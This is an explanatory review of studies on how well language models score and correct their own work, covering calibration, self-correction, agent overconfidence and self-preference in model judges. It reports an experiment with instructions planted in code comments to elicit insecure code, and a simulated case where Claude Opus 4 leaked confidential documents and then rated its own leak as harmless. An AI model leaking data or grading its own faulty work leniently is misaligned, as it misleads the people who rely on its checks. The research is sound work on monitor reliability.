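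Suppose the agent writes ten messages: six sound ones that score 0.98 each and four faulty ones that score 0.92 each. Every sound message scores higher than every faulty one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But the average score is 0.96, while only 60% of the messages are sound. A threshold of 0.80 would release all ten messages, while a threshold of 0.95 would stop only the four faulty ones. The company can't know which threshold separates sound messages from faulty ones without checking some messages by other means.

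A score can also be calibrated but fail to distinguish sound messages from unsound ones. If 900 of 1,000 closing messages are sound and the model gives all 1,000 a score of 0.9, the scores match the success rate exactly, but the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts outputs into bins by score, often ten, and finds the gap between the average score and the success rate in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, with larger bins given more weight. The ten messages above all fall into the top bin, so their ECE is 0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a sound output counts as 1 and a faulty one as 0. It reflects both ranking and calibration, and lower is better. The ten messages have a Brier score of 0.34. A model that gave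 each of them 0.6 would get 0.24, even though its scores wouldn't separate the sound messages from the faulty ones.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. With enough labelled outputs, a company can estimate the actual probability that each score corresponds to and convert the score to it, for example by treating 0.92 as close to zero. This conversion keeps the outputs in the same order, so it can't fix a score that ranks them badly.

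### What P(True) adds

Kadavath and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, programming and other tasks. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, especially with short answers.

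Researchers trained models to estimate, before answering a question, the chance that the model knew the answer. The largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia questions like those it had trained on, but only 0.606 on a passage-completion task. A self-score that works on one kind of task may therefore fail on another.

A system can use a self-critique score for selective answering, releasing only the outputs with the highest scores. The share it releases is called coverage, and lower coverage should mean a lower error rate among the released outputs. But asking the model to judge its answer takes a second pass, so the score should predict errors better than the information already available from the first pass.

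*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) makes this comparison with five small open models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. One baseline averages the log-probabilities of the words in each answer option, and the other sums them. Both use the resulting probability of the chosen option as the score. The table shows AUROCs.

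| Model | Test | Averaged likelihood | P(True) | Summed likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| Phi-2 | ARC-Challenge | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | ARC-Challenge | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 |
| Qwen-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Phi-2 | TruthfulQA | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

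Qwen-7B's result on ARC-Challenge is the most favorable to P(True). The model got about 40% of all the questions wrong. If it answered only the questions with the highest scores, it could keep its error rate to 10% while answering 46% of the questions using P(True), 33% using summed likelihood and 1% using averaged likelihood. At 80% coverage, however, summed likelihood had a lower error rate than P(True) (23.5% against 27.1%), partly because the two methods do not always choose the same answers.

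In the same result, ranking improved (AUROC rose from 0.555 to 0.886) but calibration worsened (ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.239). P(True) was much more useful for deciding which answers to trust, even though it estimated less accurately how often they were right.

On TruthfulQA, summed likelihood beat P(True) for all five models. For TinyLlama, the smallest, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.363, so it tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones. For Qwen-1.5B, another small model, changing the opening sentence of the prompt raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. A model that has learned a misconception will probably call it true when asked, but the two tests differ in too many ways to show that this is the cause.

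The DeepSeek model did poorly despite having learned from a reasoning model's output, but it had no chance to reason because Phalod read the probability of "True" immediately after the question. The model also answered only 28% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, not much better than picking one of four options at random. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well reasoning models can check themselves, though it is good evidence that P(True) needs testing on each model and task.

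### Does revising on a critique help?

Two methods from 2023 use written critiques to guide a model's later output. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model writes an answer, gives itself written feedback, revises the answer using that feedback, and repeats. Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, works across several attempts at a task. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an evaluator scores an attempt and a model turns the score into specific written advice, which the agent can use in the next attempt.

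Both methods showed gains, but *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of the gains came from how the tests were set up. Reflexion's test on factual questions used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. When the correct answers were used in the same way for GPT-3.5, its accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without them, one round of self-correction cut its accuracy to 38.1%. Many of the wrong options were plausible, and the request to review the answer may have pushed the model towards them. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two.

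In Self-Refine's constrained-writing test, self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0, but the feedback prompt contained instructions that the first prompt had left out. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the score was 81.8 without self-correction and 75.1 with it.

Self-correction also needs to be compared with other uses of the same computation. One round takes three calls to the model, one each for the answer, the feedback and the revision. On the mathematics problems, taking a majority vote over three independent answers raised the accuracy of one version of GPT-3.5 from 76.7% to 82.5%, while one round of self-correction lowered a later version's accuracy from 75.9% to 75.1%.

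Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research up to May 2024 and reached a narrower conclusion than Huang and colleagues' title suggests. They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct itself in general tasks. Self-correction did work when the model had reliable outside feedback or large-scale training for the purpose, or when the task was unusually well suited to it, such as one whose answer splits into parts the model can check separately. The main obstacle was producing good feedback, because a model may be unable to find an error that it could fix if someone pointed it out.

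### When a second pass pays

Whether revision helps depends on how much there is to repair. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the arithmetic. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*.

Suppose 900 of the refund agent's 1,000 messages are sound, and revision repairs 40% of the faulty ones and spoils 5% of the sound ones. It repairs 40 messages and spoils 45, so the company pays for a second pass and gets five more faulty messages. Revision breaks even when the share of sound messages, *a*, equals *r*/(*r* + *h*), where *r* is the share of faulty messages repaired and *h* is the share of sound messages spoiled. In this example, that is 89%. As the agent's accuracy rises, revision must spoil a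 smaller share of sound messages to be worthwhile.

Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, including several trained for reasoning, on three sets of questions. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal inference. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most in mathematics, rising from 17.4% to 43.0%, although revision also made 19% of its correct answers wrong. Its first score is very low for that model on such problems, so some of the gain may have come from a weak first attempt, the flaw that Huang and colleagues found in Self-Refine's test.

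Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer and can correct mistakes along the way, so some self-correction has already happened when a separate critique begins. In Zhang's mathematics test, Phi-4-reasoning-plus got 1,220 of 1,319 problems right at first and 1,216 after revision, having fixed 27 wrong answers and introduced 31 new errors. However, its initial reasoning hit a length limit on about half of the problems, so the test doesn't show what the model could do with unlimited reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with more errors to fix, gained 6.5 points from revision, correcting 48% of its wrong answers and spoiling 4% of its right ones.

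Researchers have also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train models to check and correct their own answers. Huang and colleagues found failures when they prompted models without such training, and these failures may not occur in models that have had it.

Some newer evidence also supports prompting alone. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding an explicit critique before each revision improved small Qwen models in most settings. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 55.6% to 58.0% on 500 mathematics problems, and from zero to 6.67% (two problems out of 30) on the 2025 AIME competition. However, *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared models with people doing the same revisions and found that, on questions with objective answers, prompting a model to reconsider without new information amounted to generating another answer. In that case, a company might do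 better to sample several answers and take a vote.

### Self-scores on agent tasks

Most of these studies used questions with short answers, which frontier models can score well. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a set of private multiple-choice questions, two models had better Brier scores than the human tester. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.103 and consistently understated its confidence. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

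The results on agents' work are much worse. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A fresh copy of each model then inspected that model's finished code and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | AUROC of the estimate | AUROC when told to find bugs | AUROC before the work began |
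|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The models' estimates were far too high and barely separated good code from bad. The estimates seemed slightly better when the models made them before seeing any solution, perhaps because seeing plausible code raised their estimates. With only 100 tasks, that difference could be due to chance.

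Asking the models to look for bugs made their estimates less inflated. In one case, a model doing an ordinary review gave a one-line change an 85% chance of success. When asked to look for bugs, it noticed that a later function would drop the new field and gave the change 25%, and the change did fail. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-hunting prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad code by nearly the same amount, and adjusting the ordinary estimates with a standard statistical method would have calibrated them better than the prompt did. For the other two models, the estimates fell more on bad code, which suggests they got better at ranking good code above bad, but the effect wasn't statistically significant. The bug-hunting review cost more than twice as much as the ordinary one.

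Estimates made during the work were no better. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, and it fell on both successful and failed tasks. A company that stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have stopped many tasks that were going to succeed.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that research agents' stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85 at the end of a task. The studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so it is hard to say why their results differ. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* found that, on real agent traces from four models, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

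You can't multiply the scores for single steps to get a score for the whole task, because errors at different steps may be related. If an agent is right 90% of the time at each of two steps, it gets both right 81% of the time if its errors are independent, 90% if they always occur together and 80% if they never occur together. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) says that an early wrong choice of tool can leave the agent highly confident in a wrong result, and argues for estimating confidence from the whole trajectory.

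*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested whether models could pick out a successful attempt at a command-line task. For each of 100 tasks, the researchers collected 32 attempts by the small model Qwen3.5-9B, had several models score them, and took the attempt each model scored highest. Choosing at random would have succeeded 42.0% of the time, and choosing perfectly 85.0%. Choosing by Qwen3.5-9B's own scores succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the scores of GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model. The scores were useful for ranking attempts, but they could be very inaccurate as estimates of success. On one task from a second benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B scored 31 of its 32 attempts as successes when only one was.

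### Knowing and acting

An agent may also fail to act on a problem that its self-critique correctly identifies. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 impossible command-line tasks, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 84.4% of the tasks, but it also avoided inventing a result, stopped in the required way and gave the right reason in only 40.6%.

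They also asked GPT-5.5 to estimate the probability that a shop task like those in τ-bench was feasible. On tasks held back for testing, these estimates had an AUROC of 0.631. An automated search then adjusted the agent's prompts and surrounding software, rewarding only correct stops on impossible tasks. The AUROC rose to 0.858, but the share of feasible tasks the agent completed fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. The test had only 32 feasible tasks, with one run of each. Even so, a company that tuned its agent only to recognise failure could end up with one that gets less work done.

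Training can make a self-score more honest. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence at each step of a task. If *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for eventual success and 0 for failure, the training included a reward of

1 − (*c* − *Y*)².

An agent earns the highest average reward by stating its true probability of success. If it will succeed 70% of the time, it averages 0.79 by stating 0.7, but only 0.70 by stating 1. In a text-based household simulation, the training cut the ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing task success. The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one, which a retry loop requires.

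GPT-5.5, the newest proprietary model in these agent studies, dates from April 2026. Later models may score their own work more accurately, but a company would have to test that on its own tasks.

### Critiques that gather new evidence

In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the reviewing model could read the code but not run it. Suvarna and colleagues' models judged a written record of each attempt. Neither study's models could test whether the work succeeded.

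A critique that only rereads the answer has no more information than the model had when it wrote the answer. It can catch a slip, such as a sum that doesn't add up. But if the error comes from a missing fact, internal feedback can't supply that fact, as *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A test or a tool call returns a result that doesn't depend on the model's assumptions.

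In the refund example, a model that rereads only the message "$54.04 is on its way" finds no evidence of an error. If it rereads the stored tool results, it can find a misread price or the missing refund call. If it looks up the order again, it can also find that a refund that appeared to go through was later rejected.

CRITIC, a method from the same period as Self-Refine, has a model check its answers with a code interpreter or a web search and then revise them. Kamoi and colleagues' survey reports that CRITIC improved results with these tools, but it lists the version without them among the failures. The models were GPT-3 and Llama 2, both now very old, but this direct comparison isolates the effect of outside evidence better than most.

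*SAFE* (2026) applies the same idea to questions that take several steps of reasoning. A separate verifier compares each step with the supplied evidence and sends the generator back with feedback when the evidence doesn't support the step. SPARC's checks before a tool call likewise use the tool's specification as well as the model's assessment.

Companies' descriptions of their products can blur this distinction. In *Meet the researcher fighting AI hallucinations at Google Cloud* (Morange, 2026), Cyrus Rashtchian describes prompting a model to do something and then prompting it again to check its work, which the article calls "critique and revise". The article also describes a search system that compares what it has found with the original request and keeps searching until it has enough to answer. The second prompt alone is the kind of self-check that Huang and colleagues found unreliable,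 while the further searches can bring in facts the model didn't have. The article gives no error rates for either method.

A model with access to tools can still misjudge its own work, because it chooses what to test and interprets the result. It may write a test that its faulty code passes, or look up the wrong order again. After Chen and colleagues tuned their shop agent, they used a neutral prompt to ask it to reconsider its judgments about feasibility. It corrected 58% of its wrong judgments and made only 2.5% of its right ones wrong. The agent could gather more evidence between the two judgments, so the request alone may not explain the corrections. In the command-line tasks, which they scored differently, the same request produced no improvements.

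For claims that code can verify, the software should run the check itself and give the result to the model, however high the self-score.

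## Do models judge their own work too leniently?

When the refund agent gives its own closing message a score of 90, the message may deserve it, or the agent may be scoring its own work too leniently. A judge shows self-preference if it rates its own output higher than the quality warrants. This is hard to measure because a strong model's answers often deserve high scores.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, and the panel as a whole also ranked Opus's answers first by a wide margin. Qwen3.8-27B placed its own answer above only 18.8% of the others, but its answers were the weakest of the eight. Because the answers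 differed in quality, these self-rankings alone don't establish that Opus was extremely biased or that Qwen was modest.

### Separating bias from quality

One solution is to have different judges rank the same answer. Ansari and colleagues compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank from the other seven judges. All the judges read the same text, so its quality can't explain a gap between the two ranks. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

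| Judge | Competing answers it ranked below its own | Places higher than other judges ranked the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.2% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.8% | 0.32 |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. But the size of this gap is a poor guide to which judge is fairest, because a model whose answers already rank near the top has little room to raise them. The other judges ranked Opus's answers at about 2.0, so Opus could raise them by only one place, and it raised them by almost exactly that much.

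Scores and rankings can also give different results. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. A judge that scores all answers strictly can give its own answers low scores and still rank them near the top.

The other judges could also be wrong. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that models disagree with one another about their own work, but not that they overrate it. A model presumably writes and judges answers by the same standards, so it will approve of what it included. A company still has reason to worry, because a checker that shares the writer's standards will also share any mistakes in them.

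Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks with known answers. Twelve models wrote programs for problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and then judged whether each program would pass each of a set of tests. Running the tests gave the right answer. For each judge, Pombal and colleagues calculated

ratio = (share of its own failures that it passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes).

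For example, a judge might wrongly pass 15% of the tests that its own programs fail and 10% of the tests that unrelated models' programs fail. Its ratio would be 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient to both. The researchers also calculated a similar ratio for other models in the judge's family, such as when Claude Sonnet judges code by Claude Haiku.

| Judge | Code: own work | Code: same family | Medical: own work | Medical: same family |
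|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 11.91 | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.97 | 8.95 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.21 | 1.41 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.62 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.20 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.12 | 1.06 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 needs careful interpretation. GPT-5 must have wrongly passed at most about 5% of the unrelated models' failures, since no judge can wrongly pass more than 100% of its own. It was the most accurate judge in the test, with 97% of its verdicts correct. But its few errors were disproportionately on its own code, where a company using GPT-5 to check GPT-5 would need it to be strict.

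Strong models also tend to make subtler errors, which any judge might miss. To account for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratio in the hardest group was only 1.13, so subtle errors may explain part of its apparent leniency.

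The medical columns come from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with human-written criteria for judging the answers. It has no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues treated the majority verdict of five judges as correct. Most of the ratios are close to 1, and the Llama judges scored their own answers more strictly than other models' answers. GPT-5 was the main exception, scoring its own answers four to five points too high on a 100-point scale, after adjusting for how strict it was in general.

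On a third benchmark, IFEval, the judges only had to check simple instructions, such as a ban on commas. The ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two of the twelve were clearly above 1. Checking a short log for a refund call is perhaps more like this task than like predicting whether a program will pass a test, but none of these studies tested claims against tool results.

### Judges that underrate themselves

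Another approach is to compare answers of equal quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two models score answers to 100 everyday requests, then paired answers whose scores were within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. Twenty other models then chose the better answer in each pair. Each judge saw every pair twice, once in each order, and its choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times.

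Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer in 74.1% of the pairs that included one. When both answers came from other models, it consistently chose a given answer 43.4% of the time, so its bias was 30.7 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the corresponding figures were 19.3% and 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points.

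GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro determined which answers counted as equal in quality, and their scores were only moderately correlated (0.66). On deliberately difficult cases, three human experts agreed with the method about 80% of the time on whether two answers were equally good. A judge that seems to underrate its own answers may therefore be detecting real faults in them.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a factor in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by having models select items instead of writing text. Ten models each chose 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as an event or a character, and repeated the task 30 times. The same models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average of 4.88 and the other models' selections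 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges whose scores varied little, with at least 81% of their ratings for each quality on two adjacent scores. But the bias varied by roughly half a point from one judge to the next in a version of the analysis that let it differ between judges. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that some judges favour themselves and others do the opposite.

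A judge's uncertainty can also look like self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues (2026), cited by Chae and colleagues, attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges that can't tell which answer is better. Such a judge will often pass bad answers, whether they are its own or another model's.

The same model can also judge its own work leniently on one task and harshly on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the harshest judge of its own answers to everyday requests, but it was 1.78 times as likely to pass its own failing code as code from unrelated models. A company can't assume that a model's published self-preference figure holds for a different task, such as handling refunds.

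### Recognition and familiarity

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for self-preference. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own text, and found that models better at this favoured their own text more. The same year, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed that judge models favour text that is familiar to them, whoever wrote it.

They measured familiarity by perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a model. If the model gives the tokens in a text probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

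perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if every probability is 0.25, it is 4. A model chooses likely tokens when it writes, so its own text usually has a low perplexity for that model.

If familiarity is the whole cause of the leniency, a judge should be just as lenient toward another model's text when that text is equally predictable. If recognition is the cause, the judge should be more lenient only toward text it identifies as its own.

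Pombal and colleagues tested both with the nine open-weight models in their study. They first compared outputs in the most predictable quarter, where a judge's own work and other models' work should be about equally familiar. The ratio there was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the leniency towards code. On HealthBench it was 1.03, but the nine judges' overall ratios averaged about 1 on that benchmark, so there was almost no bias to explain.

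They then asked each judge whether it had written a given output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own programs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. This fits the recognition explanation but doesn't prove that recognising a program makes the judge lenient. A judge might claim a program as its own because the code looks right, and pass it for the same reason.

Neither test covered GPT-5, which showed the strongest bias, because measuring perplexity requires access to the model's internals. The judges also showed more self-preference on their longer outputs. The medical study by Ansari and colleagues found the same for simulated conversations with patients but the reverse for single answers.

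The story selections are some evidence against the familiarity explanation. Each model had recognisable habits, and about half the time a simple classifier could identify which of the ten models had made a selection. Chae and colleagues argue that judges should have found their own selections the most familiar, yet the judges didn't favour those selections on average. This evidence is only indirect, though, because a typical choice of ingredients is not the same as a predictable sequence of words.

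### Judging work in the same conversation

A company might ask the agent, right after it drafts a message, whether the message is correct. The request then arrives in a conversation that already shows the draft as the model's own turn. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that this arrangement alone makes models more lenient. They presented the same work to ten models in three ways:

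- In a fresh context, the user's message contains the work and asks for a rating.
- In the previous-turn version, the work appears as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn version, the model produces the work and rates it in a single response.

Self-attribution bias is the difference between the rating in a fresh context and the rating in either of the other versions. It differs from self-preference because the work and the judge stay the same, and only the work's position in the conversation changes.

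In one test, the models tried to fix bugs in real software projects and rated their fixes, and the projects' tests determined which fixes worked. In an analysis of code written by GPT-5, the AUROC of the ratings was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn version and 0.89 in the same-turn version. The ratings separated good code from bad less well in the last two versions because they rose mainly for faulty code.

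In Kaddour and colleagues' study, fresh copies of newer models did little better than guessing on harder programming tasks, so the 0.99 result is not a reason to expect fresh contexts to work well in general.

Safety judgments shifted too. Khullar and colleagues planted instructions to write insecure code in the comments of code files, and kept the cases in which the model followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the insecure code when the conversation presented the code as its own. In another test, with simulated company email, Claude Opus 4 leaked confidential documents. It sometimes rated the leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context but 0 when the leak appeared as its own previous action. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

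Simple questions produced a similar effect. After choosing an answer to a multiple-choice question, models raised their rating of the option they had chosen.

More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of code, and found no consistent change in the bias. Similarly, when Pombal and colleagues tested self-preference on IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged more accurately with more reasoning, but its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to around 1.6. The margins of error are wide enough that this increase could be due to chance.

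### Why tests on stored examples miss the bias

Testing a checker on a fixed set of good and bad outputs can miss its leniency toward its own work, because such sets often contain work by people or other models. When Khullar and colleagues inserted GPT-5's code into a conversation as if Claude Sonnet 4 had written it, Claude's ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn versions. The bias largely disappeared because Claude hadn't written the code.

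Suppose a company tests its refund agent by writing 200 closing messages, half of them false, inserting each one as the agent's own turn, and asking the agent to rate it. The agent may tell the true messages from the false ones almost perfectly, and the company will set its threshold based on that result. In live use, the agent rates messages it has just written, and the same threshold may let through many more false ones. A realistic test has to use messages the agent wrote itself, presented for rating as they are in the live system.

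The bias sometimes appeared with other authors' work, particularly in a set of 200 computer-use scenarios that included scam emails and malware warnings. Bad results on stored examples are therefore a reason for concern, even though good results don't rule out the bias.

An easy remedy is to have the software copy the request, the tool results and the draft into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. This takes more processing than a follow-up question, because the model has to read the material again instead of reusing its earlier computation. However, a new conversation removes only self-attribution bias. The judges in the medical and coding studies saw their own work in a separate prompt, and many still favoured it.

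Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, and none of their models was newer than GPT-5. They did not test long conversations with dozens of tool calls, like those of many company agents.

### The self-correction blind spot

Leniency can also affect what a model fixes. Khullar and colleagues cite Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which found that models corrected errors in text from an outside source but failed to correct the same errors in their own output. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot.

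It adds to Huang and colleagues' tests, in which self-correction gave poor results. A model that leaves an error in its answer may lack the knowledge to correct it. But if it corrects the same error in text supplied by a user, it has the knowledge and isn't applying it. Suppose the refund agent writes that $45.04 is on its way, when the order lookup shows $54.04. It might leave the amount unchanged when asked to revise its own message, but correct it if the message appeared to come from a colleague. Presenting the draft as outside text would make sense for revision as well as for rating, though Khullar and colleagues tested only ratings.

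### Telling the judge who wrote the work

If the position of the work in the conversation affects how leniently a model judges it, telling the model who wrote it might too. The studies' findings on this seem to conflict.

Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure code in a fresh context and either told the model that it had written the code, told it that another model had, or didn't mention who wrote it. Each model's average ratings in the three cases were usually within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The researchers conclude that telling a model who wrote the work has little effect compared with placing the work in the model's own turn.

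Chae and colleagues found that a judge model gave higher ratings to work labelled as its own. They took pairs of story selections that the judge had rated about equally, one its own and one from another model, and labelled each as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half the labels were false. The "own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, whether or not it was true, and the actual author made no difference.

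Six of the ten judges rated work higher when it was labeled as their own and lower when it was labeled as another model's, compared with their earlier ratings without labels. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease. Llama 4 Maverick rated work lower under both labels.

In a second test, the judges rated research proposals on ten-point scales. The "own" label raised the overall rating by 0.20 points and the novelty rating by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility rating by 0.12.

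The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the measured effects are similar in size. Half a point on Khullar's scale is about 5% of its range, while Chae's effects are about 7% for the story selections and 2% for the proposals. Khullar and colleagues call a shift of that size small because the arrangement of the conversation had a much larger effect. Chae and colleagues tested whether the shift differs from zero and found that it does. The tasks also differ, since there is more room for opinion about a story than about a security hole.

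Ansari and colleagues tested the effect of labeling answers with the models' real names. The judges ranked the answers to 200 of the medical questions twice, once without names and once with them. Self-preference was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with the names shown, a reduction of about 8%. For individual judges, the reduction was statistically clear only for Claude Opus 5. The bias therefore remained when the names were hidden, which is the more obvious precaution.

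Unlike the label "your own", a model's real name marks an answer as the judge's own only if the judge can identify that name as its own. A real name also carries a reputation. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which the label "Claude" raised the scores that several companies' models gave and "Gemini" lowered them.

A company has no reason to tell a checker which model wrote a message, and leaving the label out takes no extra work. But the medical judges favoured their own answers even without labels, so the text itself must contain enough cues to cause this bias.

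### Leniency towards the same family

If a judge favours its own output, it may also favour the output of closely related models, which often share training data and methods. A company that has one Claude model check another would then get a less independent check than it expects.

The coding results above are the strongest evidence that they do. GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to pass failing code from gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, as failing code from unrelated models. gpt-oss-120b was even more lenient with GPT-5's code than with its own. But on the medical criteria, the Llama and Claude judges were stricter with related models than with unrelated ones.

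Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. That figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't show how much a judge favours the other model in its family.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by never letting a judge assess its own output. They used four older open-weight model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Judges from each family compared every pair of families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

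Awuni and colleagues compared the support each model family got from its own judge with the support it got from the other three. Support is the share of comparisons a family wins, with a tie counting as half. A more obvious measure compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, but across the four families this almost exactly followed answer quality (a correlation of 0.95). By that measure Qwen, which had the best answers, looked very biased, with a gap of 16 percentage points, while Yi, which had the worst, looked neutral.

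| Family's answers | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 7.6 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 3.4 |

Qwen and Yi are equally biased. The Yi judge preferred Yi's answers in just under half of the comparisons, but the other judges rated them even lower.

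Familiarity seems to explain much of this. On average, judges gave tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues included this difference in their statistical analysis, the effect of belonging to the same family shrank by 61% but didn't disappear. They don't treat this as proof that familiarity is the cause.

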